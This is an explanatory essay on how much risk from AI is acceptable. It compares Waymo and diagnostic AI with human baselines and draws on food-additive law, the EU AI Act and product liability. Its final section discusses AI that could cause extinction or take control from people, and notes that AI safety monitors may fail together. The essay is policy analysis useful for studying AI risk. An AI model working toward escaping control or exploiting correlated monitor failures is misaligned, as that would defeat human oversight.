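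Independent researchers found a smaller but still large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared crashes up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes by automated cars, while people often don't report their own, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions and counted only the automated cars' crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles.

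The results also differed between cities. According to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small. The president of IIHS concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Both analyses depend on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish little or nothing, so nobody can do the same calculation for them.

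### How much safer the public wants driverless cars to be

Many people want self-driving vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published a survey of 499 people in China. Some judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable from human drivers, and others did the same for self-driving vehicles. The researchers compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it would have to be about a hundred times lower than existing traffic risk.

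By Waymo's own figure for injury crashes, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which would meet the lower standard. The IIHS figure for police-reportable crashes puts them at about 3.2 times as safe, too low to meet that standard, and both figures are far below a factor of a hundred.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. They attributed these demands partly to a dislike of leaving decisions to algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. That belief is often mistaken, but a driver who is much safer than average would increase her risk by switching to a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than average. She can reasonably compare the car with her own driving, although a transport minister should compare it with all the drivers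 it would replace.

High standards can also lead to more deaths. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complained that people have expected automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with tens of thousands of deaths a year. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled many possible futures and found that allowing automated cars on the road when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. This result depends on people continuing to use the cars after the first crashes. One pedestrian's death effectively ended Uber's programme, and a serious injury to another effectively ended Cruise's.

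### A diagnosis system that is often wrong

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated patients based on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed 83 percent of them correctly, compared with 36 percent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

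MAI-DxO fails a zero-error test, since it would misdiagnose about 170 of every 1,000 patients like those in the hard cases. But the physicians would misdiagnose about 640. If a hospital rejected the system because it makes mistakes and left these patients to generalists, far more of them would be misdiagnosed.

The comparison is less useful for deciding whether a particular hospital should use the system. Many hospitals would send such difficult patients to specialists, who might do better than generalists. The scores also don't measure how harmful each mistake is. Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment may do no harm, while missing an infection could kill someone. And although the system would make 470 fewer mistakes among the 1,000 patients, it could misdiagnose up to 170 people whom the physicians would have diagnosed correctly, leaving them worse off.

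### When comparison misleads

A system can beat a poor baseline and still be dangerous. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline. American roads have more than twice as many deaths per mile driven as British ones, so a car as safe as the average American driver would be far less safe than the average British driver. The same problem arises if a company compares its chatbot with an understaffed helpline. A regulator could instead compare the system with people who have enough time, training and sleep to do the task, which is close to Britain's "careful and competent" standard.

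Comparison can also mislead if the system moves harm onto other people. A driverless car that brakes hard at every shadow might protect its passengers while other drivers crash into it. Waymo's cars don't seem to have this problem, since Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. But a study that counted only injuries to the cars' own passengers could not have detected the problem. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors of hazardous sites to subtract from a measure's benefits any risk it transfers to other people.

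A lower rate of harm can still mean more harm if people use the system much more. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, driverless taxis would cause more injury crashes in total only if people travelled more than about five and a half times as far in them as in the cars they replaced. Such an increase in use is unlikely for cars but easy to imagine for software. Suppose physicians diagnose 1,000 of the hard cases a month and get 640 wrong, and MAI-DxO then diagnoses 5,000 and gets 850 wrong. Whether the increase in wrong diagnoses matters depends on what would have happened to the other 4,000 patients without the system. It may have harmed many of them if they would have seen a good specialist, but most of them gained if they would have seen nobody.

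In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject average human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. In Cruise's accident, for example, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road, something few human drivers would have done. Copies of the same software can also fail together. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at about the same time.

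This is a good reason to examine how a system fails as well as how often, but a weaker reason to ignore the human record, because a fatal crash does the same harm whichever kind of mistake caused it. Khlaaf and Myers West also write mainly about weapons and military decisions, where comparable human records are scarcer than for driving.

### Tying the threshold to the evidence

A developer still has to show that its system meets the threshold, and safety engineers do this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the three layers of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, the evidence is the data or test results that support it, and the argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim.

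Suppose a regulator requires driverless cars in Phoenix to have at most half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. A developer claims that the next version of its software will meet this limit. The evidence might be the current version's crash record and many simulated drives with the new version. The developer also needs an argument for why that record is relevant to the new software, why the simulation is realistic, and why the human benchmark is fair. If the argument fails, the claim is unsupported even if every number is correct.

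Waymo makes a similar distinction. Before releasing a new version, it uses its safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and it later uses the crash record to check that decision. It says that its crash data don't show whether the cars are safe enough.

Many AI systems do tasks that have no known correct answer, so nobody can count their mistakes. *A Structured Approach* proposes reusable patterns of argument for such cases and applies its approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, where nobody can check which bid deserved to win. The developer can instead argue that the system is no worse than the officials who do the job now, or use a substitute for the correct answer, such as agreement among experts.

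For example, suppose two panels of officials separately judge 200 old bids and disagree on 30, or 15 percent. The department decides in advance that the system may disagree with each panel on at most 15 percent of the bids. The system then judges the same bids and disagrees with one panel on 26 and with the other on 28. This supports the claim that the system agrees with officials about as often as they agree with each other.

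Showing that the system is no worse than the officials doesn't show that its judgments are fair, because the officials and the system could all favour large companies. The developer would need different evidence for fairness, such as a test that changes only the bidder's name and size and checks whether the score changes. The officials' own process may never have passed a safety assessment, so "no worse than now" could still be bad. If the system relies on another company's language model, that company can update the model at any time, and the argument may no longer hold, without the developer being warned.

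Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a safety case can show that a system meets a threshold but can't determine what the threshold should be. They criticise Google DeepMind for describing a safety target based on a safety case. In their view, society should first decide how much risk to accept, and the developer should then show that its system stays below that level.

### Who should set the threshold

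AI developers often decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that companies with an interest in selling AI are choosing how much risk everyone else must bear, including how many deaths are acceptable. They say companies and some AI safety organisations justify this by citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence.

Their model of a better approach is Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and helped found modern risk analysis. Like Lowrance, Starr thought that experts should only estimate risks, and he regarded experts who also decided which ones to accept as a sign of an autocratic society. (He did recommend a figure for nuclear power, a maximum of about one death per 10,000 people a year, which is the same as HSE's later limit for the public.)

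*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, public agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies have to show that they meet it, and inspectors check that they do. AI has relied mainly on companies' own policies and voluntary commitments. Laws have begun to change this, but Europe's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models still lets the companies that sign it write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

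Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators the most legitimate actors to set limits on acceptable risk. A company that releases a model accepts some risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to do that. It also lets a regulator treat different dangers consistently, so that companies don't spend heavily on one risk while neglecting another that is just as likely to kill people. Unlike a rule that requires a particular safeguard, a limit leaves companies free to find better ones.

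Koessler and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Nobody can yet reliably estimate many of the risks of advanced AI, partly because people can use the same model for many good and bad purposes. A strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates, even if the estimates were wrong. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much companies should spend on safety. For now, they therefore recommend that limits on risk inform decisions but not determine them. The limits would help decide which abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, should trigger extra safeguards, because testers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its risk.

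The need to weigh harms against benefits is a weak argument for leaving the decision to companies, because a company that releases a model has already weighed them and may not have told anyone how. A better argument against a strict numerical rule is that risk estimates are unreliable, but this applies just as much to a company's own limit as to a government's.

Governments might also set bad limits, because AI companies lobby them and some governments want to use AI quickly for their own purposes. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accuse the US Department of Defense of adopting AI without the safety methods it normally requires, so a limit isn't democratic just because a government sets it. Governments also differ in how they limit risk. Behrens and Özcan report that American nuclear operators must keep the yearly risk of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000, while France's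 limit is ten times stricter. Britain relies more on requiring operators to show that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The best way to set an acceptable level of risk may depend on how well people can measure the harm. A government could set a numerical limit for driverless cars today, because it could check the limit against records of crashes and mileage. It couldn't yet do the same for every harm that a general-purpose model might cause, but it could publish proposed limits and invite objections. Britain's figures for nuclear risk began in a similar way. The Health and Safety Executive drew them up after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, said in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He asked for a published document so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

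## How law has written zero-risk and acceptable-risk rules

In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer, however small the dose. Regulators have worked with this rule, known as the Delaney Clause, for almost seventy years, so there is an unusually long record of what happens when a legislature requires zero risk.

### The Delaney Clause

New York congressman James Delaney proposed the rule after the FDA allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. He said the decision had opened a door to carcinogens (cancer-causing substances) that "should be slammed shut and locked". According to *Les v. Reilly*, a 1992 Ninth Circuit appeals court decision about the clause, scientists told Congress that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. Congress therefore barred regulators from treating any additive as safe once they found it caused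 cancer in people or animals. It extended the rule to colourings in 1960.

In *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, Turner (1998) admires the Delaney clause for separating science from policy. Scientists decide whether a substance causes cancer, and Congress has already decided that nobody may add such a substance to food. Lowrance proposed the same division, but the clause sets the acceptable risk at zero.

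The clause bans an additive outright once an appropriate test shows that it causes cancer in an animal at any dose, even if people eat far less of it. Because the ban depends on finding a hazard, in practice nobody has to measure the risk.

The ban was also narrower than its reputation suggests. *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (Merrill, 1988) lists several exceptions to the definition of "food additive". The table shows how the law treated different carcinogens in food before 1996.

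| Carcinogen | Rule |
|---|---|
| New additive or colouring | Banned at any level |
| Pesticide on a raw crop | Allowed up to a limit that weighed benefits against risks |
| Pesticide in processed food | Allowed if no more concentrated than the limit for the raw crop |
| Drug given to farm animals | Allowed if an approved method found no residue in the meat |
| Ingredient with official approval from before 1958 | Outside the clause |
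| Substance that occurs naturally in the food | Outside the clause |

Merrill, a former chief lawyer of the FDA, found that by 1988 the agency had relied on the clause only four times to keep a substance out of food.

### When laboratories find smaller traces

In 1955, chemists testing food for pesticides usually reported anything below 0.05 parts per million as zero. New methods made the tests more than a thousand times as sensitive. In a survey from the early 1980s, FDA researchers found residues of 60 chemicals in 120 foods, and Merrill estimates that the 1955 methods would have missed 39 of them. *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation* (Hutt, 1985) reports that by 1985 chemists could detect some substances at parts per quadrillion. Chemists had learned that the whole food supply contains low levels of carcinogens, and the FDA had to start setting acceptable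 levels for them.

A food could therefore go from containing "no" carcinogens to containing several without any change in the food. Regulators responded by interpreting the rules more narrowly. The dye Green No. 5 contains traces of a carcinogen left over from manufacturing, but the FDA approved it in 1982 because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. A court upheld the decision. According to Michigan State University, the general exception lets a proven-safe ingredient contain a carcinogenic impurity.

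In *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, an opinion on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, the US Justice Department concluded that once the FDA has approved a method of finding residues in meat, it need not switch to the best one available. Meat can therefore count as having "no residue" because an older test found none, even when a better test exists.

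An AI law could run into the same problem if it banned any chatbot that had ever given a lethal dose in a test. As testers got better at finding rare failures, more chatbots would fail, including some safer than those that had passed a few years earlier.

### Attempts to allow very small risks

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in laboratory animals. Many diabetics relied on it. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress dropped the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the tumours in rats came from a process that does not occur in people.

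The FDA next tried to make an exception itself. It estimated that Orange No. 17, a dye in cosmetics, would cause cancer in at most one in 19 billion users, and Red No. 19 in at most one in nine million. If all 240 million Americans had used both dyes for life, Orange No. 17 would have caused about a hundredth of a case on average, and Red No. 19 up to 27 cases. The FDA approved both in 1986, arguing that it could ignore trivial risks. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals the next year, even though it agreed that some of the risks could fairly be called trivial. Merrill notes that the FDA's reading would have left the clause with no effect, because the clause would have banned only additives that the general safety rule already banned.

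The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the same argument for four pesticides that can become more concentrated when food is processed. In *Les v. Reilly*, the Ninth Circuit also rejected it. The judges acknowledged that critics thought the clause unwise, but wrote that any change was "for Congress to direct."

Raisins illustrate the critics' point well. Suppose the limit for each of two pesticides on grapes was 10 parts per million. The law would ban a weak carcinogen in raisins if it reached 12 parts per million as the grapes dried, but allow a strong carcinogen that stayed at 9 parts per million. The National Academy of Sciences called this kind of result the Delaney Paradox.

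Turner argues that there was no paradox, because Congress had deliberately tied the limit for processed food to the limit for the raw crop. He also shows that the ban was easy to avoid. The EPA often set limits for raw crops far above the residues that farmers actually left on them, so processors could easily stay within the limits. Even if Congress intended this arrangement, it was a poor way to protect people from the strongest carcinogens.

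### What replaced zero for pesticides

In 1996 Congress passed a law requiring pesticide residues in both raw and processed food to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The House of Representatives voted for it 417 to 0. The law also required the EPA to reassess every existing residue limit within ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that the law did not repeal the Delaney Clause, although many newspapers reported that it had, and that the clause's zero-risk standard still covers other food additives.

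A congressional report interpreted the standard as at most one extra cancer per million lifetimes. If everyone in a country of 265 million people had the maximum exposure, the standard would allow each pesticide to cause up to about 265 extra cancers over those people's lifetimes. Food and Water, a campaign group in Vermont, opposed the change, arguing that "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'"

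The old law had let regulators weigh the benefits of a carcinogenic pesticide on fresh fruit against its risks, with no fixed limit on the risk, so contrary to the slogan, it had never guaranteed "no cancer". Congress gave up a ban that covered some processed foods and adopted a stricter standard for all food, with an extra margin of safety for children. A family that ate more fresh fruit than processed fruit may well have been better protected under the new law.

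### Red No. 3

The original clause still applies to colourings. In an order in the Federal Register (2025), the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3, effective January 2027 for food and January 2028 for medicines taken by mouth. Two studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats fed a diet containing up to 4 percent of the dye.

The FDA thinks these tumours are weak evidence of a risk to people. The dye seems to cause them by raising a hormone that affects rodents much more than humans, and researchers found no such tumours in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. Even people who consume the most get less than a hundredth of the daily dose that had no relevant effect on the rats' thyroids. In a single order, the FDA concluded that Red No. 3 meets the general standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm", which is safety in the engineering sense, but that the Delaney Clause required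 it to treat the dye as legally unsafe.

The public probably gains little from this ban, but it also loses little, because the dye only colors food red and manufacturers have other ways to do that. Diabetics would have lost much more from the saccharin ban. A zero-risk rule is easier to accept when the banned product has good substitutes.

The rule also took a long time to have this effect. The FDA stopped allowing Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 because of the tumours in rats, but it left the dye in food until campaigners petitioned for its removal. After the FDA applied the clause, it rejected an objection from a company that uses the dye to check whether medicine is evenly mixed into animal feed, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

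### The benzene decision

In the 1970s the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for workplace exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. OSHA had assumed that exposure at 10 parts per million would cause some leukaemia, but had not found that it had ever done so.

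The leading opinion, which no majority joined in full, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call driving a car unsafe despite its risks. OSHA therefore had to show that a workplace posed a significant risk before it could tighten the rules. As rough markers, the opinion said that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of death from inhaling petrol vapour might well seem significant to a reasonable person. It left OSHA to judge the risks in between.

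OSHA did the analysis and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. For seven years, while officials gathered evidence, employers could legally expose workers to ten times that much benzene. Under the benzene decision, a chemical stays in use until the regulator shows a significant risk, so workers bear the burden of uncertainty. The Delaney Clause puts more of that burden on manufacturers, because a positive animal test is enough for a ban.

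### The case for bright lines

A bright-line rule sets a limit and leaves no room to weigh costs and benefits. It is easy to apply. The FDA can ban an additive under the Delaney Clause by showing only that it causes cancer in animals, whereas OSHA had to estimate how many workers would get leukaemia at each level of exposure before it could limit benzene.

A bright-line rule is also hard to bargain away, as the case of Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 shows. Merrill reports that, according to a congressional committee, the FDA's staff and commissioner were at first unwilling to approve the dyes. Merrill also reports that the White House budget office seems to have played a significant and perhaps decisive part in changing their minds. The Justice Department reportedly insisted that the FDA withdraw its statement that the dyes cause cancer, but the court decided the case as though the FDA had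 never withdrawn it. Under an acceptable-risk rule, the same pressure might have produced a slightly lower risk estimate, and few people outside the government would have noticed.

The drawback is that the clause matters only when the general safety rule would have allowed the additive. In 1969, for example, the FDA took the sweetener cyclamate off the market without using the clause. When the two rules conflict, the clause either corrects a mistaken estimate of risk or bans something nearly harmless, as it seems to have done with Red No. 3.

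The argument for a bright line is therefore strongest where people have little reason to trust the risk estimates. This favours bright lines for AI, since the estimates are poor and often come from the companies that want to sell the systems. But under a bright line, companies would argue about definitions instead. The FDA has to decide what counts as an additive, which animal tests are appropriate and whether benign tumours count as cancer. An AI company could similarly claim that a damning test was unrealistic or that its product was not an AI system.

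### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both absolute bans and acceptable-risk rules. Article 5 forbids certain uses, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database, or guessing employees' emotions from their expressions (except for medical or safety reasons). Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applications. Companies may sell these systems if they manage the risks and the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

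Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), sees the bans in Article 5 as a precaution against harms so serious that no safeguard could make them tolerable. But some of the bans require more judgment than this suggests. The Act forbids manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It forbids police to use live facial recognition in public, with exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

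The European Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9 was stricter. It would have required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable, because a company can nearly always reduce risk a little further and the draft set no stopping point.

They based this partly on the history of medical devices, where European law used the same phrase. An international standard had let manufacturers consider cost, much as Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" test does. The Commission objected in 2010, and the revised standard required manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of cost. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations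 in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safety measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that requiring companies to reduce risk regardless of cost leads them to hide their trade-offs rather than stop making them. Their evidence that companies hide trade-offs is thin, because it comes from advice to manufacturers and not from a study of what manufacturers did. Their main point doesn't depend on that evidence, because a company with a finite budget has to stop reducing risk at some point. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which required reasonable judgments and allowed companies to weigh costs and benefits openly. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide how much discrimination is acceptable, because companies have no special authority to decide this.

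The final text is a compromise that requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", but only those they can "reasonably" mitigate. It does not mention cost. Teichmann reads the text as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable".

This reading is sensible, but the Act's wording doesn't settle whether it is correct. Suppose a company could halve the errors of its hiring software by using fifty times as much computing power. A strict reading would require this because it is technically feasible, while Teichmann's reading would let the company refuse if the cost were far out of proportion to the benefit. The Act also sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, as Teichmann notes, so companies will depend heavily on technical standards and guidance to decide what is acceptable.

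The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. The original bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. They could apply sooner partly because they did not depend on a technical standard for acceptable risk.

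### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

This ban is easy to check when an app advertises that it can undress people. An inspector can read the advertisement and try the app on a photograph of a consenting colleague, without estimating a probability or finding a victim. If the law instead required that nobody suffer harm from fake nudes, she would have to find victims, who may not know the images exist, and show which app produced them.

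The ban is harder to apply to general-purpose models. In January 2026, many people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women. Grok also answers questions and writes code, so an inspector can't classify it by its purpose. A ban covering only apps made for producing such images would miss Grok, while one covering every model that could produce them would require harm to be impossible, a standard few image models could meet. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed exempting systems with effective safety measures. To apply a test like that, an inspector has to judge how often the safeguards fail and how hard a user has to work to defeat them, so she is assessing residual risk again, even though the law calls the rule a ban.

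Even a perfect model of what the ban covers would leave some doubt, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. People can also download an image model and run it at home, where inspectors cannot see what they make. Many women could still have fake nudes of themselves online after the ban removes apps from European app stores, so regulators should count victims as well as banned apps.

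### Liability without a promise of zero risk

A government can also let a product onto the market and make the manufacturer pay if it injures someone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 (the old rules still cover earlier ones). It treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

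A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. Courts ask what the public is entitled to expect, not what the particular victim believed. They consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether the product keeps learning after release. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it can cut someone. The release of a safer chatbot does not by itself make an older one defective.

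Suppose the medicines chatbot tells a father to give his daughter ten times the right dose, and she is badly injured. Even if the company shows that this happens only once in ten million answers, it might still be liable, because a court could decide that parents are entitled to expect correct doses from a product sold for that purpose.

English judges have disagreed about how much safety people may expect under the same test in Europe's original 1985 directive. In 2001 the High Court heard claims from 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test for it. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, so the infected bags were defective even if nobody could have avoided the infections. In a 2016 case about a hip implant that broke, another judge stressed that safety is relative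 and that courts may consider a product's benefits and whether anyone could have avoided the risk. He found the implant was not defective.

The first ruling is close to a zero-risk standard for compensation. The blood service had to compensate the people it infected, but hospitals did not have to stop giving transfusions. Liability also gives a company a reason to make its product safer. If it expects to pay €1 million for each serious injury, it saves money by adopting any safeguard that prevents one for less than that. This incentive is weaker if victims rarely sue or can't prove their case.

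Proof is especially difficult with AI, because a victim can't see how the model works. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, courts must presume that the product was defective. They must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A breach of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could trigger this presumption, but only once those duties apply.

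A company can still escape liability in most EU countries if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. A woman rejected by hiring software because of her sex would have to sue under another law. The Commission proposed a separate directive that might have made such a claim involving an AI system easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

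## Whether catastrophic risks need a near-absolute standard

Some researchers think that AI that could kill everyone, or permanently take control away from people, needs a far stricter standard than a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. This is because a court can order a company to compensate an injured child, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

### The argument from irreversibility

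Engineers have made most technologies safer partly by learning from accidents. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, investigators worked out what had gone wrong, so other companies could avoid the same mistakes. But if an AI system killed everyone, nobody could investigate the failure and build a better one, so developers would have to get it right the first time.

Other ordinary safeguards also stop working against catastrophic risks. Liability makes a company careful only if it expects to be around to pay damages. Nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole world the way a patient can refuse a risky operation.

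Yampolskiy concludes that such a technology must be 100 percent safe. Irreversibility makes this kind of failure much worse than others and means we can't plan to correct it afterwards, but a person can accept both points and still tolerate a very small risk. Forbidding any risk of extinction would also rule out every option, since people would face some risk without AI, for example from an engineered virus that AI might have helped to stop.

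Weighing costs against benefits in the ordinary way supports a very strict limit on catastrophic risk. At HSE's 2003 value of about £1.3 million for preventing a death, preventing eight billion deaths is worth about £10.7 quadrillion. Removing a 1 percent chance of extinction is then worth about £107 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year, and removing a one in 100 million chance is worth about £107 million. This calculation ignores everyone who would have been born later, and many philosophers think those people matter most.

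### Russell's limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wants a fixed limit on risk rather than perfect safety. He thinks the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be around one in 100 million a year, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* article. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before launching it.

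Russell bases the number on nuclear power, where regulators limit the yearly chance of a meltdown, and argues that a disaster for all of humanity calls for a much lower limit. His limit is 10,000 times stricter than the American one for serious damage to a reactor's core. The difference in severity is even larger. A 2005 United Nations report estimated that the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill about 4,000 people, and extinction would kill about two million times as many.

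HSE's limits for individuals would be far too lax for extinction risk. If the chance of extinction were one in a million a year, each person's risk of dying from it would also be one in a million, which HSE calls "broadly acceptable". Yet this would average 8,000 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 80 at Russell's limit.

If the limit of one in 100 million a year applies to each AI system separately, and a thousand systems only just meet it, the total risk could be about one in 100,000 a year. A regulator who wanted to keep the total at one in 100 million would have to divide that amount among all the developers.

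### Why the period matters

A yearly risk that sounds small can become large over a lifetime. If there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 63 percent.

| Risk each year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6 percent | 63 percent |
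| 1 in 1,000 | 1 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

People often quote a probability of disaster without saying what period it covers. InternetUA reports that Russell contrasted his limit with the estimates of some AI executives, who put the risk at one in ten or one in five. Such estimates usually cover the whole development of advanced AI, not a single year. A one in ten chance spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.2 percent a year, which is still roughly 200,000 times Russell's limit.

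The table assumes that the risk stays the same every year. If it started at 1 percent and halved each year, the total risk over all future years would stay below 2 percent. A high risk that people quickly reduce can therefore be less dangerous than a lower one that never falls. The annual risk could also rise, if AI becomes more powerful faster than people learn to control it.

### Whether anyone can show that the risk is so low

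No developer can show by testing that the annual risk of a catastrophe is as low as one in 100 million, because by the rule of three, that would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, so they calculate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts.

Developers can't yet do this convincingly for AI. An AI's monitors may fail together, as separately written programs can, so developers can't simply multiply their failure rates. There is also no agreed list of the ways a very capable model could cause a catastrophe.

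In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when experts calculate a tiny probability, the chance that their reasoning is flawed can be much larger than that probability. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in 100 million, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error. If the true risk is 1 percent in those cases, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, a thousand times what the developer calculated.

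Anthropic has found it hard to establish even whether a model has dangerous abilities. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

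A defender of Russell's limit can reply that this uncertainty is the developer's problem. We wouldn't accept "nobody knows how likely this plane is to crash" as a reason to let an airline carry passengers in it. This is a good reply, but defenders should admit that if nobody can show that a system meets the limit, the limit effectively bans that kind of system until someone finds a better way to show it. The exact number then matters little, because a developer who can't show that the risk is below one in 100 million probably can't show that it's below one in a million either.

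### The cost of delay

A ban would also lead to deaths if AI could have prevented them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

We can roughly compare the deaths from delaying advanced AI with the deaths from extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Extinction would kill eight billion people. A year's delay is then worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than six million divided by eight billion, or about one in 1,300.

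If the risk is 5 percent and another year of research would cut it to 4 percent, waiting saves 80 million lives on average and loses six million. If the risk is already one in 100 million, removing it would save only 80 lives on average, far fewer than a year's delay would lose. The lives lost to delay are therefore a good reason to reject a zero-risk standard, but not a very low-risk one. Counting future generations would favour longer delays, although it would also add to the benefits that delay postpones.

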